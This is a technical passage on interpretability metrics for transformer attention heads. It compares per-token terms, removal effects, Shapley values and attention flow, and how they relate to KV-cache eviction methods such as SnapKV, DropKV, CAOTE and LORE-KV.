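The gate doesn't weaken the competition between tokens. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gate acts after the softmax and leaves the normalization unchanged. Masking token $j$ still divides the other weights by $1-\alpha_j$. Since the gate depends only on the query position, the effect of removing token $j$ becomes $g \odot (o - o_{-j})$.

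Removing an ordinary token may shift more weight to tokens that contribute to the output in a gated model, because the sink is smaller and absorbs less of the freed weight. For many equally weighted tokens with value vectors of length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.2, the gap between the per-token term and the removal effect is about 45% of the term. If a sink with a value vector of zero takes 71% of the attention, the gap falls to about 13%. A gate can therefore reduce the gap for the first token while increasing it for all the others.

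### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention removes the shared denominator altogether. It calculates each weight from that token's score alone:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j + b)}}$$

*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) recommends setting $b$ near $-\log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, which keeps the total weight from growing with the length of the text. When a mask sets $s_j$ to minus infinity, the token's weight becomes zero and no other weight changes. The output is then

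$$o_{-j} = o - \alpha_j v_j$$

so the removal effect is exactly the per-token term. Within a head, splitting the output, zeroing the value and masking the score all give the same answer. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero has no effect on the output by any of them.

Deleting the token from the input can still give a slightly different result, even in the first layer. If the model recalculates $b$ for the shorter text, small weights grow by a factor of about $n/(n-1)$, an increase of about 1% for 100 tokens.

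Experiments with sigmoid attention also support the view that normalization causes sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a sink measure of 45.11% with the softmax and 2.46% with unnormalized sigmoid attention in models of a billion parameters. Sinks reappeared when the sigmoid weights were made to sum to 1. Dropping the normalization had little effect on how well the models predicted text. Fu and colleagues found slightly lower average accuracy on eight tests in models of 340 million parameters, at 46.6% with sigmoid attention and 47.3% with the softmax.

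### Designs in current models

Gating is the most common of these designs in recent open models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists gated attention in Tencent's Hy4, Kimi K3, Inkling 2 Mini, and an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October 2026. An extra term in the denominator is less common. Besides gpt-oss, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names MiMo-V2-Flash, and the gallery lists learned sinks in a coding model that Recursive released in October 2026. The gallery lists neither design for other new models, such as a reasoning model from Aleph Alpha. None of its entries from September to November 2026 lists sigmoid attention weights, the only design that makes masking and value zeroing agree, so that design is rare in practice.

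Many recent models also have fewer attention heads that these measures could apply to. In Qwen3.8-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers use gated attention. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which stores the text in a fixed-size memory instead of keeping a key and value vector for each token. These layers have no softmax weights to hold fixed or redistribute.

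## Tokens that repeat one another, and the choice of a zero point

Removing an attention sink can change a head's output by much more than the sink's per-token term. When tokens repeat one another, their terms are large, but removing one of them changes the output little.

Suppose the head at "she" gives "Anna" and "Clara" a weight of 0.45 each and "met" a weight of 0.1. Both names have the value vector $(1, 0)$ and "met" has $(0, 1)$, so the output is $(0.9, 0.1)$. Masking "Anna" raises the weight of "Clara" to 0.82 and that of "met" to 0.18, so the output becomes $(0.82, 0.18)$. Masking "met" instead changes the output to $(1, 0)$.

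| Token | Attention weight | Length of term | Length of removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| "Clara" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| "met" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The split ranks "met" last and removal ranks it first.

The more often a text repeats something, the less the output changes when one copy is removed. Suppose nine tokens, each with a weight of 0.1, supplied $(1, 0)$ in place of the two names. The output would be the same, and "met" would have the same weight as each copy. Removing "met" would still move the output by 0.14, but removing one copy would move it by 0.016.

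### Removing several tokens together

To find out what the names do as a pair, we have to remove both. Let $T$ be the set of removed tokens and $S$ the set that remains, with a total weight of $M_S$. Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ be the weighted averages of the value vectors in each set. The head output is $M_S\,\mu_S + (1-M_S)\,\mu_T$. Deleting the terms in $T$ without renormalizing changes it by

$$(1-M_S)\,\mu_T$$

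while masking the scores in $T$ changes it by

$$(1-M_S)(\mu_T - \mu_S)$$

A token's per-token term is its contribution to the head's output, and its removal effect is the change in the output when the token is masked. Per-token terms add up, so deleting the terms for both names subtracts $(0.9, 0)$ from the output. Masking both names leaves "met" with all the attention and moves the output by $(0.9, -0.9)$, a vector of length 1.27. Removal effects therefore do not add up, since this length is 5.5 times the sum of the effects of masking each name separately.

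In a well-known philosophical example of this problem, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one throw at a time makes no difference to the outcome, so neither throw appears to matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that experiments on neural networks miss redundant causes for this reason, and recommends removing combinations of components. Mueller also acknowledges that causes in neural networks usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect, and that no one had yet found full redundancy like that of the two throws in a large language model. Duplicated tokens in a head fall between full redundancy and simple addition. Removing "Anna" has some effect as long as another token supplies something different, but the effect is small, and a ranking or a cutoff can easily miss it.

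Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 157 facts from long documents and finds that 59 have a copy elsewhere, in 56 cases on another page. When a test masks one copy, a model can often still answer the question. To build one benchmark, researchers masked one page element at a time to find the evidence for each answer, then filtered out ambiguous cases. This procedure kept 68% of 115 questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of 30 questions whose fact had a copy. A benchmark built this way therefore contains too few of the cases in which single removals fail.

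The same difficulty arises with training data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners whose works are nearly identical. Leaving out either owner's work hardly changes the model, so leave-one-out would pay neither owner. The paper proposes using the Shapley value instead.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. Applied to a head, it adds the tokens one at a time, records how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages these changes over every possible order. If $F(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are available, token $j$ receives

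$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \big[F(P_j \cup \{j\}) - F(P_j)\big]$$

where $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders of $n$ tokens and $P_j$ is the set of tokens that come before $j$ in that order. The amounts add up to the full output minus $F(\emptyset)$, the output with no tokens.

Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, "Anna" with weight 0.8 and "Clara" with weight 0.2, and both supply the same vector $v$. With renormalization, the output is $v$ whether one name or both are available. If the output with neither name is set to zero, the first name added contributes $v$ and the second contributes nothing. Each name comes first in one of the two orders, so averaging over the orders gives each name $v/2$ despite the unequal weights. The split by source token gives "Anna" $0.8v$ and "Clara" $0.2v$, and leave-one-out gives both zero.

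In the example with three tokens, each name receives $(0.50, -0.16)$ and "met" receives $(-0.09, 0.43)$. The lengths are 0.52 and 0.44, so the names rank above "met" again. But the length for "met" is large for a token with a weight of 0.1, because "met" comes first in a third of the orders, and a token on its own gets all the attention. Even if its weight were almost zero, it would receive about $(0, 0.33)$. In a head with many irrelevant tokens, the Shapley value would give each of them credit for the orders in which it comes first.

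A token's Shapley value also depends on how we treat the weights of absent tokens. If the other weights stay fixed, each token contributes $\alpha_j v_j$ regardless of the order in which we add tokens, so its Shapley value equals its per-token term. Using Shapley values therefore still requires choosing whether to renormalize the weights.

Calculating it exactly requires the output for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ tokens, so researchers usually sample random orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares methods for choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, and finds leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited but less suitable when accuracy and robustness matter more.

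### Which attention scores are Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) state in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores can be Shapley values for any payoff, except in degenerate cases.

That claim is too strong. Suppose each token is assigned any number, and the payoff of a set is the sum of its tokens' numbers. Each token then adds its own number regardless of order, so the numbers are both Shapley values and leave-one-out scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof for attention weights rules out only one payoff, the total attention from the available tokens, with an absent token's share passing to the others. Their proof for leave-one-out shows that the Shapley value also counts a token's effects on smaller sets. But the average of a token's effects can still equal its leave-one-out score, as it does when the payoff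 is a sum. Shapley values and leave-one-out scores do generally differ when one token's effect depends on which others are present.

Their positive result concerns attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities. They calculate the maximum flow once for the whole network and define the payoff of a set of tokens in one layer as the flow through them. This payoff is again a sum, so the flows are Shapley values by construction. The proof also assumes that blocking one token leaves the others' flow unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. In their example, two tokens can each send 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone could fill that capacity, just as either name alone could supply $v$. Recalculating the flow for every set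 would give each token a Shapley value of 0.25, but a single calculation for the whole network could assign all 0.5 to one of them.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) show in *Generalized Attention Flow* that a network often has many maximum flows, so the 2021 scores are not well defined. They add a term that selects a single flow, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values for the payoff that sums the tokens' flows.

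Their experiments suggest that this property guarantees little about the quality of an explanation. They masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens in a text, highest-scoring first, and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's original answer. On long movie reviews, the fall was 0.313 for flow through the attention weights, 0.329 for the raw weights, and 0.498 for flow through the weights multiplied by their gradients. Both flow methods give Shapley values, but for different payoffs, and only one of the payoffs depends on the model's answer.

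### Adding a constant to every value vector

The equal division between "Anna" and "Clara" required giving the empty set a value of zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) calls this a convention and notes that some researchers use another fixed baseline. An ordinary softmax over no tokens is undefined, so the head's computation doesn't provide a baseline. If we had chosen $v$ as the baseline instead, both names would have received zero.

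The split also depends on a zero point. If we add the same vector $b$ to every value vector in a head with $n$ source tokens, the attention weights do not change. Because they sum to 1, the head output changes from $o$ to $o + b$.

| Measure | Change for token $j$ |
|---|---|
| Per-token term | $\alpha_j b$ |
| Shapley value with renormalization, empty set at zero | $b/n$ |
| Removal effect | None |

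Adding a constant $b$ to every value vector doesn't change the removal effect, $\alpha_j(v_j - o_{-j})$, because $v_j$ and the competitor mean $o_{-j}$ both shift by $b$. In the Shapley value, only the first token in each order gains $b$, and each token comes first in $1/n$ of the orders, so each token's Shapley value shifts by $b/n$.

Subtracting $(1, 0)$ from every value vector in the three-token example gives both names a value vector of zero and changes that of "met" to $(-1, 1)$. The length of each name's term falls from 0.45 to 0, while the length of the term from "met" rises from 0.1 to 0.14. This reverses the ranking by length, but the removal effects are still 0.12 for each name and 0.14 for "met".

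None of this need change the model. If we add $b$ to the value vectors of one head and subtract $b\,W_O$ from the output bias $b_O$, which the layer adds after combining its heads, the layer's output is the same for every text. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for studying language models, uses this fact to move the value biases out of the heads by default:

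$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h\,W_O^h$$

Kobayashi and colleagues left the value biases in their norm-based analysis, so it can give two researchers different scores for the same model, depending on their software. Value zeroing has the same problem, because zeroing a value vector removes a different amount after the shift than before it. Score masking gives the same result with or without the shift, since the attention weights still sum to 1 after masking.

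Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed a similar problem with images. They shifted the input pixels of a handwritten-digit classifier from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases so that every prediction stayed the same. Plain gradients did not change, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients starting from an image of zeros gave different explanations. Starting integrated gradients from a black image avoided the problem, because the value for black had shifted with the other pixels. But the black image failed as a starting point when they added a checkered pattern instead of the same number everywhere. The competitor mean is more reliable here because it moves with any vector added to all the value vectors.

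The choice of zero as a reference point is partly arbitrary, because one can divide a constant between the heads and the layer's output bias in any way without changing what the model computes. A head that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream, but the layer still adds its bias. The constant may well matter to later layers, but no single source token is responsible for it. Moving the value biases into the output bias is a sensible convention, though it doesn't remove everything the value vectors share. The matrices that produce the value vectors can also make them point in a common direction, as happens for later tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

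### When an output bias cannot absorb the constant

A fixed output bias can cancel a constant $b$ added to the value vectors only if $b$ changes the output by the same amount at every query. Heads in gpt-oss have an extra term in the softmax denominator, so adding $b$ changes the output by $0.2b$ when that term has a weight of 0.8 and by $0.7b$ when it has a weight of 0.3. No single bias can cancel both. The same is true of a 2023 proposal by Miller, described in *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), that adds a fixed constant to the denominator, and of sigmoid attention, whose weights can also have a different total at each query. In a head with an output gate $g$, the change becomes $g \odot b$, which varies with the query, so a fixed bias could cancel it only if added before the gate.

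In gpt-oss and with sigmoid attention, the zero point has a clearer meaning, because zero is what the head outputs when it attends to nothing. gpt-oss would also output zero for an empty set of tokens, so the Shapley value no longer needs a convention for that case. Suppose the extra term has a weight of 0.5, "Anna" has 0.4 and "Clara" has 0.1, and both names supply $v$. On its own, "Anna" would get a weight of 0.44 and "Clara" 0.17. Averaging over the two orders in which the names can be added gives $0.39v$ to "Anna" and $0.11v$ to "Clara", which is close to their per-token terms and far from an equal division.

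### How many tokens does a head need?

Repetition and shared constants both affect how many tokens a model appears to use. The set formulas imply that renormalizing brings the head output closer to the original when $\lVert\mu_T - \mu_S\rVert$ is smaller than $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$. If the average kept and discarded value vectors are equally long, this happens when the angle between them is less than 60 degrees.

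*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* includes an extreme case in which every value vector is the same. Suppose 1,000 tokens have equal weights and the model needs 90% of the output's usual length to make a good prediction. The head must then keep 900 tokens without renormalization, but only one with it. So a head can need many tokens just to keep its output long enough, even if they contain no distinct information.

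Mudarisov, Burtsev and State measured the requirement in real models by keeping only the highest-ranked tokens at every query, in every head and layer. They ranked tokens either by attention weight or by the length of the per-token term. The table gives the number of tokens each attention operation had to keep to limit the rise in the model's average loss on web text to 5% or 10%.

| Model | Ranked by | 5%, not renormalized | 5%, renormalized | 10%, not renormalized | 10%, renormalized |
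|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Weight | 226 | 7 | 206 | 4 |
| Gemma-7B | Length of term | 227 | 11 | 205 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Weight | 33 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Length of term | 31 | 24 | 21 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | Weight | 14 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | Length of term | 14 | 14 | 9 | 11 |

The results with and without renormalization come from separate runs on 50 documents each, and the surviving records do not show whether they used the same documents and numerical settings. A mismatch is unlikely to explain a drop from 226 to 7, but it could explain the rise from 9 to 11 in Mistral. Gemma-7B is also unusual. Limiting just its first layer to 128 tokens without renormalization raised the loss by 71%. The later Gemma-2-9B needed only 12 tokens without renormalization at the 5% tolerance.

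If the increase in Mistral is real, attention sinks may be the cause. Ranking tokens by the length of their terms tends to discard sinks, which changes the output little without renormalization but makes it too long with renormalization. The same effect would also explain why, after renormalization, ranking by length required more tokens than ranking by weight in all three models. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

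Renormalization also changed how the number of tokens needed grew with the length of the text. In a second experiment, the models answered a question by choosing among six places, using one supporting fact that stayed the same while the researchers added unrelated text. The average loss on the answer could be at most 0.10 above the unrestricted model's. Without renormalization, Gemma-7B needed 64 tokens with no added text and 760 in the longest version, which had about 4,000 tokens of background. With renormalization, it needed 32 in both. Much of the growth therefore came from the way the head combined the kept tokens, not from a need for more facts. The result depends on the tolerance, however. When the loss could rise by 0.20, the number needed with renormalization grew from 8 to 32. The unrestricted model also did worse on the longer texts, so the permitted loss was higher there.

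The choice of zero point also affects these counts. Adding $b$ to every value vector changes the error from unrenormalized deletion by $(1-M_S)\,b$, even if the output bias absorbs the constant when all tokens are present. An equivalent version of Gemma-7B could so need more or fewer than 226 tokens, although it would still need 7 with renormalization and ranking by attention weight.

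## Which score predicts the damage when tokens are deleted from memory

Systems that run language models often keep only some of a text's tokens because memory is limited. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). It stores the keys and value vectors of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Phi-3-mini, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 gigabytes, compared with 7 for the model itself.

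One remedy is eviction, which permanently deletes some of the stored key and value vectors. Within a head, this has the same effect on later queries as score masking. The system has to choose what to delete before it knows those queries, and it usually chooses using one of the measures of a token's importance. The quality of the model's answers after the deletion is therefore a test of that measure.

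Eviction is an imperfect test, however, because it deletes thousands of tokens at once, often different ones in each head. If it happens after prefill, information from the deleted tokens also remains in the rest of the prompt's cache entries. So a score that works well for eviction may not predict what would happen if someone deleted the same words from the text.

### Four scores for the same decision

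The table shows how four methods score token $j$ at a single query. The first three keep the tokens with the highest scores. DropKV evicts those with the lowest, which is equivalent.

| Method | Score | Related measure |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | $\alpha_j$ | Attention weight |
| CriticalKV | $\alpha_j\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert_1$ | Length of the per-token term |
| AnDPro | $\alpha_j\,(o \cdot v_j)$ | Contribution weight |
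| DropKV | $\left(\dfrac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\right)^2 \lVert o - v_j \rVert^2$ | Removal effect |

CriticalKV uses its score for only part of the cache and fills the rest by attention weight alone. AnDPro's score, calculated before the output projection, is the contribution weight multiplied by $\lVert o \rVert^2$, so at a single query it ranks tokens in the same order as the contribution weight.

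Zhang and colleagues point out that AnDPro and DropKV differ most in how they treat a token whose value vector is close to the head output. AnDPro keeps the token because its value vector points the same way as the output, while DropKV evicts it because the other tokens already supply nearly the same vector.

For most tokens in a long text, the scores differ less than their formulas suggest. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 128,000 tokens, each has a weight of about 0.000008, so dividing by $1-\alpha_j$ makes no practical difference. The removal effect then has a length of about $\alpha_j \lVert v_j - o \rVert$, and the per-token term has a length of $\alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert$, so the scores differ only in whether they measure the value vector's distance from the head output or from zero.

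Suppose an attention sink with a value vector of zero receives 71% of the attention, and the many other tokens have value vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.2. The head output is short, and each of the other value vectors is about 0.95 away from it. Both measures then rank these tokens by attention weight alone. They can disagree only to the extent that the value vectors vary in length or direction.

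The measures rarely disagree about the sink here, even though they differ sharply on it in other settings. If the sink receives 71% of the attention and 1,000 other tokens share the rest, its weight is about 2,400 times their average. The sink will therefore still be kept when tokens are ranked by the length of their terms, unless its value vector is almost exactly zero.

### CAOTE and a cheaper approximation

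*CAOTE*, from April 2025, adds the removal effect to existing eviction methods. It rescales a method's scores to sum to 1 if necessary, then uses them in place of the attention weights in the formula for the removal effect. TOVA scores tokens by their attention weights at the latest query, so the formula gives the exact removal effect at that query. H2O adds up the attention each token has received from several queries, so the formula gives the removal effect for a hypothetical query with the average of those queries' weights. This may not match the effect at any real query.

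FastCAOTE, a version that needs less computation, replaces the head output in the formula with the plain average of the value vectors. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.2 3B on LongBench, a collection of 16 tasks that include question answering, summarization and code. With the full cache, the model scores 45.87.

| Original method | Tokens kept | Original | With CAOTE | With FastCAOTE |
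|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 2,048 | 14.25 | 28.87 | 28.86 |
| TOVA | 2,048 | 33.52 | 34.03 | 34.33 |
| SnapKV | 2,048 | 35.46 | 36.42 | 36.76 |
| H2O | 4,096 | 22.38 | 35.09 | 35.17 |
| TOVA | 4,096 | 38.24 | 38.57 | 38.60 |
| SnapKV | 4,096 | 40.60 | 41.30 | 41.40 |

Only the token score changes within each row, so the comparison is fairly direct. The gain is large for H2O, which did very badly in this setup, and at most 1.3 points for the other two methods. TOVA, the only method for which the formula is exact, gains the least. FastCAOTE matches or slightly outperforms CAOTE in nearly every row, so the improvement does not seem to require the exact removal effect. In the example with the sink, the average of the value vectors is also about equally far from every ordinary token, so both versions would rank those tokens in the same order.

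Adding CAOTE sometimes lowered accuracy. In a test that hides a fact in a long text, adding it to TOVA lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.172 to 0.150 when the cache kept 2,048 tokens. Adding it to SnapKV lowered accuracy slightly at three of the four cache sizes.

The formula describes the removal of one token, but the experiments processed the prompt in blocks of 128 tokens and evicted up to 128 at a time. *CAOTE* also reports results on five LongBench tasks with blocks of 32 and with the whole prompt as a single block. Adding CAOTE to TOVA raised the average score by 0.6 points with blocks of 32, but lowered it by 0.1 both with blocks of 128 and with the whole prompt. For SnapKV, the gain fell from 0.8 points to 0.3 and then to −0.1 as the blocks grew. These declines would be expected if a score for single removals became less reliable as more tokens were removed together, but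 differences this small on five tasks could be chance. H2O's gain was much larger and showed no such trend.

### When tokens leave together

Removal effects are exact for a single deletion, but they can mislead when a head must delete several tokens and some of them are redundant. In the earlier example, "Anna" and "Clara" supply the same vector, so each has a slightly smaller removal effect than "met", although "met" gets much less attention. Deleting the two tokens with the smallest removal effects removes both names and moves the output by 1.27. Deleting the two with the smallest attention weights, a cruder measure, removes "met" and one of the names and moves the output by only 0.14.

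Recalculating the scores after every eviction would avoid this, but it takes more computation, and choosing one token at a time still doesn't guarantee the best set. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They show that an efficient method for finding the best set could also be used to efficiently split a list of numbers into two equally large groups with the same sum, a problem already known to be hard.

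DropKV therefore scores each token separately and evicts the lowest-scoring ones together. Zhang and colleagues show that this comes within a constant factor of the best choice if the candidates for eviction have small weights and satisfy what they call the cone condition. The condition requires a single direction $u$ and a positive constant $c$ such that, for every candidate $i$,

$$u \cdot (o - v_i) \ge c\,\lVert o - v_i \rVert$$

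The changes caused by evicting different candidates then all point partly in the same direction, so they cannot cancel. In the example with two names, they cancel because evicting "met" moves the output in the opposite direction from evicting a name. The differences $o - v_i$, weighted by attention, add up to zero, so the condition cannot hold for all the tokens in a head unless they all supply the same vector. Otherwise, it can hold only for a subset, such as the tokens with the least attention.

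In texts of 128,000 tokens, the condition held for 91% of the sampled combinations of layer, head and query in Llama 3.1 8B and in a Mistral model, and for 76% in a Qwen model. Even where the guarantee applies, it is weak, since in the typical case it only limits the error to at most 10 to 12 times the smallest possible.

Zhang and colleagues also compared DropKV's choices with the best possible ones. They drew 20 low-attention tokens at a time and tried every way of evicting 10 or 18 of them. DropKV's error was typically within 16% of the smallest possible, and much closer in most settings.

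This experiment also gives the cleanest comparison between the removal effect and attention weight, because only the ranking changes. For tokens drawn at random or from those with the least attention, the two did about equally well, with median error ratios within 0.02 of each other. For tokens chosen because the two scores ranked them differently, the median error was 1.03 times the smallest possible for DropKV and 1.09 to 1.15 times for attention weight. In the worst 5% of these cases, the ratio was at least 1.17 to 1.26 for DropKV and 1.49 to 1.58 for attention weight, depending on the model. So the removal effect predicts the change in a head's output better, but for many tokens the difference is slight.

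### Results on whole tasks

DropKV has a larger advantage on complete tasks. It scores each token by summing its squared removal effects over the last eight queries of the prompt, then gives each token the highest score among its neighbors. The table shows average accuracy on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, with 128,000 tokens of text and 5% of the cache kept.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Mistral-7B-512K |
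|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.84 | 87.01 | 89.02 |
| SnapKV | 79.57 | 76.68 | 77.72 |
| CriticalKV | 78.72 | 77.43 | 78.06 |
| AnDPro | 79.65 | 79.90 | 81.37 |
| DropKV | 82.00 | 83.77 | 85.40 |

More than 90% of DropKV's gain over SnapKV comes from two of the 11 tasks, both of which require finding a short item in a long text. On one of them, Qwen's accuracy rose from 16.4 to 81.6. The average gain over SnapKV on LongBench, with the same share of the cache, was between 1.1 and 1.6 points. For Llama on RULER, DropKV and CriticalKV were nearly tied when 30% of the cache remained.

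Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between SnapKV and DropKV to the value vectors, but the two methods also combine queries differently. SnapKV adds up a token's attention weights over the eight queries, while DropKV in effect adds up their squares. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.08 at one query and zero at the other seven, and another has a weight of 0.015 at all eight. The second has the larger sum, 0.12 against 0.08, but the first has the larger sum of squares, 0.0064 against 0.0018. Squaring favors tokens that get a large weight from one query, which could help with finding a single hidden item. Running SnapKV with squared weights would show how much of the gain comes from the squaring.

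Multiplying by the length of the value vector seems to help less consistently. CriticalKV does slightly better than SnapKV on two of the three models above and worse on the third. *PeekKV* gives a closer comparison by testing HeadKV, which gives some heads more memory than others, with and without CriticalKV's token scores. With 10% of the cache kept, adding these scores raised accuracy on RULER from 80.6 to 81.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.1 to 74.9 for Mistral 7B. On LongBench, both models gained 0.3 points.

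### The queries that come later

The scores so far all depend on the attention weight, which changes from query to query. If a token receives almost no attention at the queries used for scoring, its removal effect there is close to zero, whatever its value vector contains. The formula is exact for those queries, but removing the token may have a larger effect at a later one.

*PeekKV* ranks heads by how strongly they attend to a single position in the prompt, and compares the ranking at one query with the ranking over the whole answer. The average rank correlation rose from 0.58 at the last token of the prompt to 0.77 at the first token of the answer. On programming tasks, the correlation at the first generated token was only 0.41, because the model often begins with keywords and punctuation. At the first token with actual content, such as a function's name, it was 0.77.

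The method therefore lets the model generate up to this first content token before evicting anything. It then calculates each prompt token's removal effect at that query, after the output projection. Groups of heads in these models share stored key and value vectors, so the method adds the scores within each group. The number of tokens a group may keep depends on how strongly its heads attend to a single position. Using removal effects to set this number as well did not improve the results.

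*PeekKV* replaced its measurements with ones from the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing those used for the token scores lowered accuracy from 89.9 to 89.3 on RULER and from 72.0 to 66.5 on the programming tasks. Also replacing those used for the head budgets lowered accuracy to 78.7 and 62.2. The choice of query therefore matters, and on RULER it matters mostly for dividing memory among heads. The experiment changed the queries but not the formula, so it can't show whether the removal effect works better than attention weight at the same query.

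One content token is also not enough when memory is very tight. With 3% of the cache kept, accuracy on RULER was 81.1% with one content token and 90.0% with eight. The errors occur when an answer is several tokens long. The query at the answer's first token attends to where the answer begins in the prompt, so the method keeps that part and may evict the rest, which the model needs one step later. With 10% of the cache kept, using eight tokens instead of one added only 2.7 points.

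*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) presents LORE-KV, which has the model sample four possible beginnings of its answer, each eight tokens long. LORE-KV averages squared removal effects, also after the output projection, over the last 32 queries of the prompt and over these continuations. It then discards the continuations, keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each head and generates the real answer. Like DropKV, it scores each token as if it were the only one deleted.

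With 128 tokens kept, Mistral 7B averaged 35.87 on LongBench when LORE-KV used only queries from the prompt. Adding one sampled continuation raised the average to 39.81, and four raised it to 40.28, compared with 42.51 for the full cache. Most of the gain therefore comes from the choice of queries, and Bilal and colleagues describe the removal effect as only a minor refinement. They also found that LORE-KV helped more on texts where the queries in the prompt and the answer differed more. AnDPro scored 38.96 without looking ahead, well above LORE-KV without continuations, so a method that uses exact removal effects can still score lower than one that uses an approximation.

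In a direct comparison of the formulas, with AnDPro given the same sampled queries, memory and selection rule, LORE-KV still did better at every amount of computation tested. This supports scoring tokens by the effect of removing them rather than by their contribution to the output, and is stronger evidence than a comparison between two complete methods. But the advantage depends on the model. On LongBench with 128 tokens kept, LORE-KV scored 46.11 with Llama 3.1 8B and the original AnDPro scored 46.06, while LORE-KV took about one and a half times as long.

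### Learning how much each head's attention matters

Eviction experiments apply the same formula to every head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn from experiments how much to trust each head's attention weights. They want to explain which earlier tokens led a model to generate a particular passage, rather than to save memory. Averaging attention weights over heads had proved unreliable for this, and removing tokens to measure their effects takes a lot of computation.

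Their method, AT2, treats a token's attention weight in each head as a separate feature. If $\alpha_j^h$ is the weight that token $j$ receives in head $h$, the token's score is

$$\tau_j = \sum_h \theta_h\,\alpha_j^h$$

The coefficients $\theta_h$ come from training on examples in which parts of the text were removed and the change in the model's output was recorded. After training, the method can score a new text without further removals. It matched methods that remove tokens many times for each text, while using much less computation. Using it to cut less important material from the context before a model answered a question also improved the answers.

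Attention weights from an ordinary run can predict the effect of deleting tokens, but this is not clear support for treating those weights as fixed. The method ignores the value vectors of the text it is scoring, so it doesn't use the per-token terms. It also learns from real deletions, in which attention shifts to other tokens. Its coefficients can therefore include the average effect of that shift and of any response in later layers.

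The success of AT2 is compatible with both views. Let $g_h$ be the direction in which the output of head $h$ affects the answer. With fixed weights, removing a token with a small weight changes the answer by about $\alpha_j^h\,(g_h \cdot v_j)$. With renormalization, the change is about $\alpha_j^h\,g_h \cdot (v_j - o)$. If the factor after the weight varies little from token to token within a head, one coefficient per head approximates it well, and training will find a suitable value whichever formula applies.

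The two views would differ on texts that repeat themselves. If the head in the earlier example could attend only to "Anna" and "met", "Anna" would have a weight of 0.82, and removing it would move the output by 1.16. Adding "Clara" lowers the weight of "Anna" to 0.45, so its score from that head falls by a little less than half, but the actual effect of removing it falls to 0.12, about a tenth of what it was.
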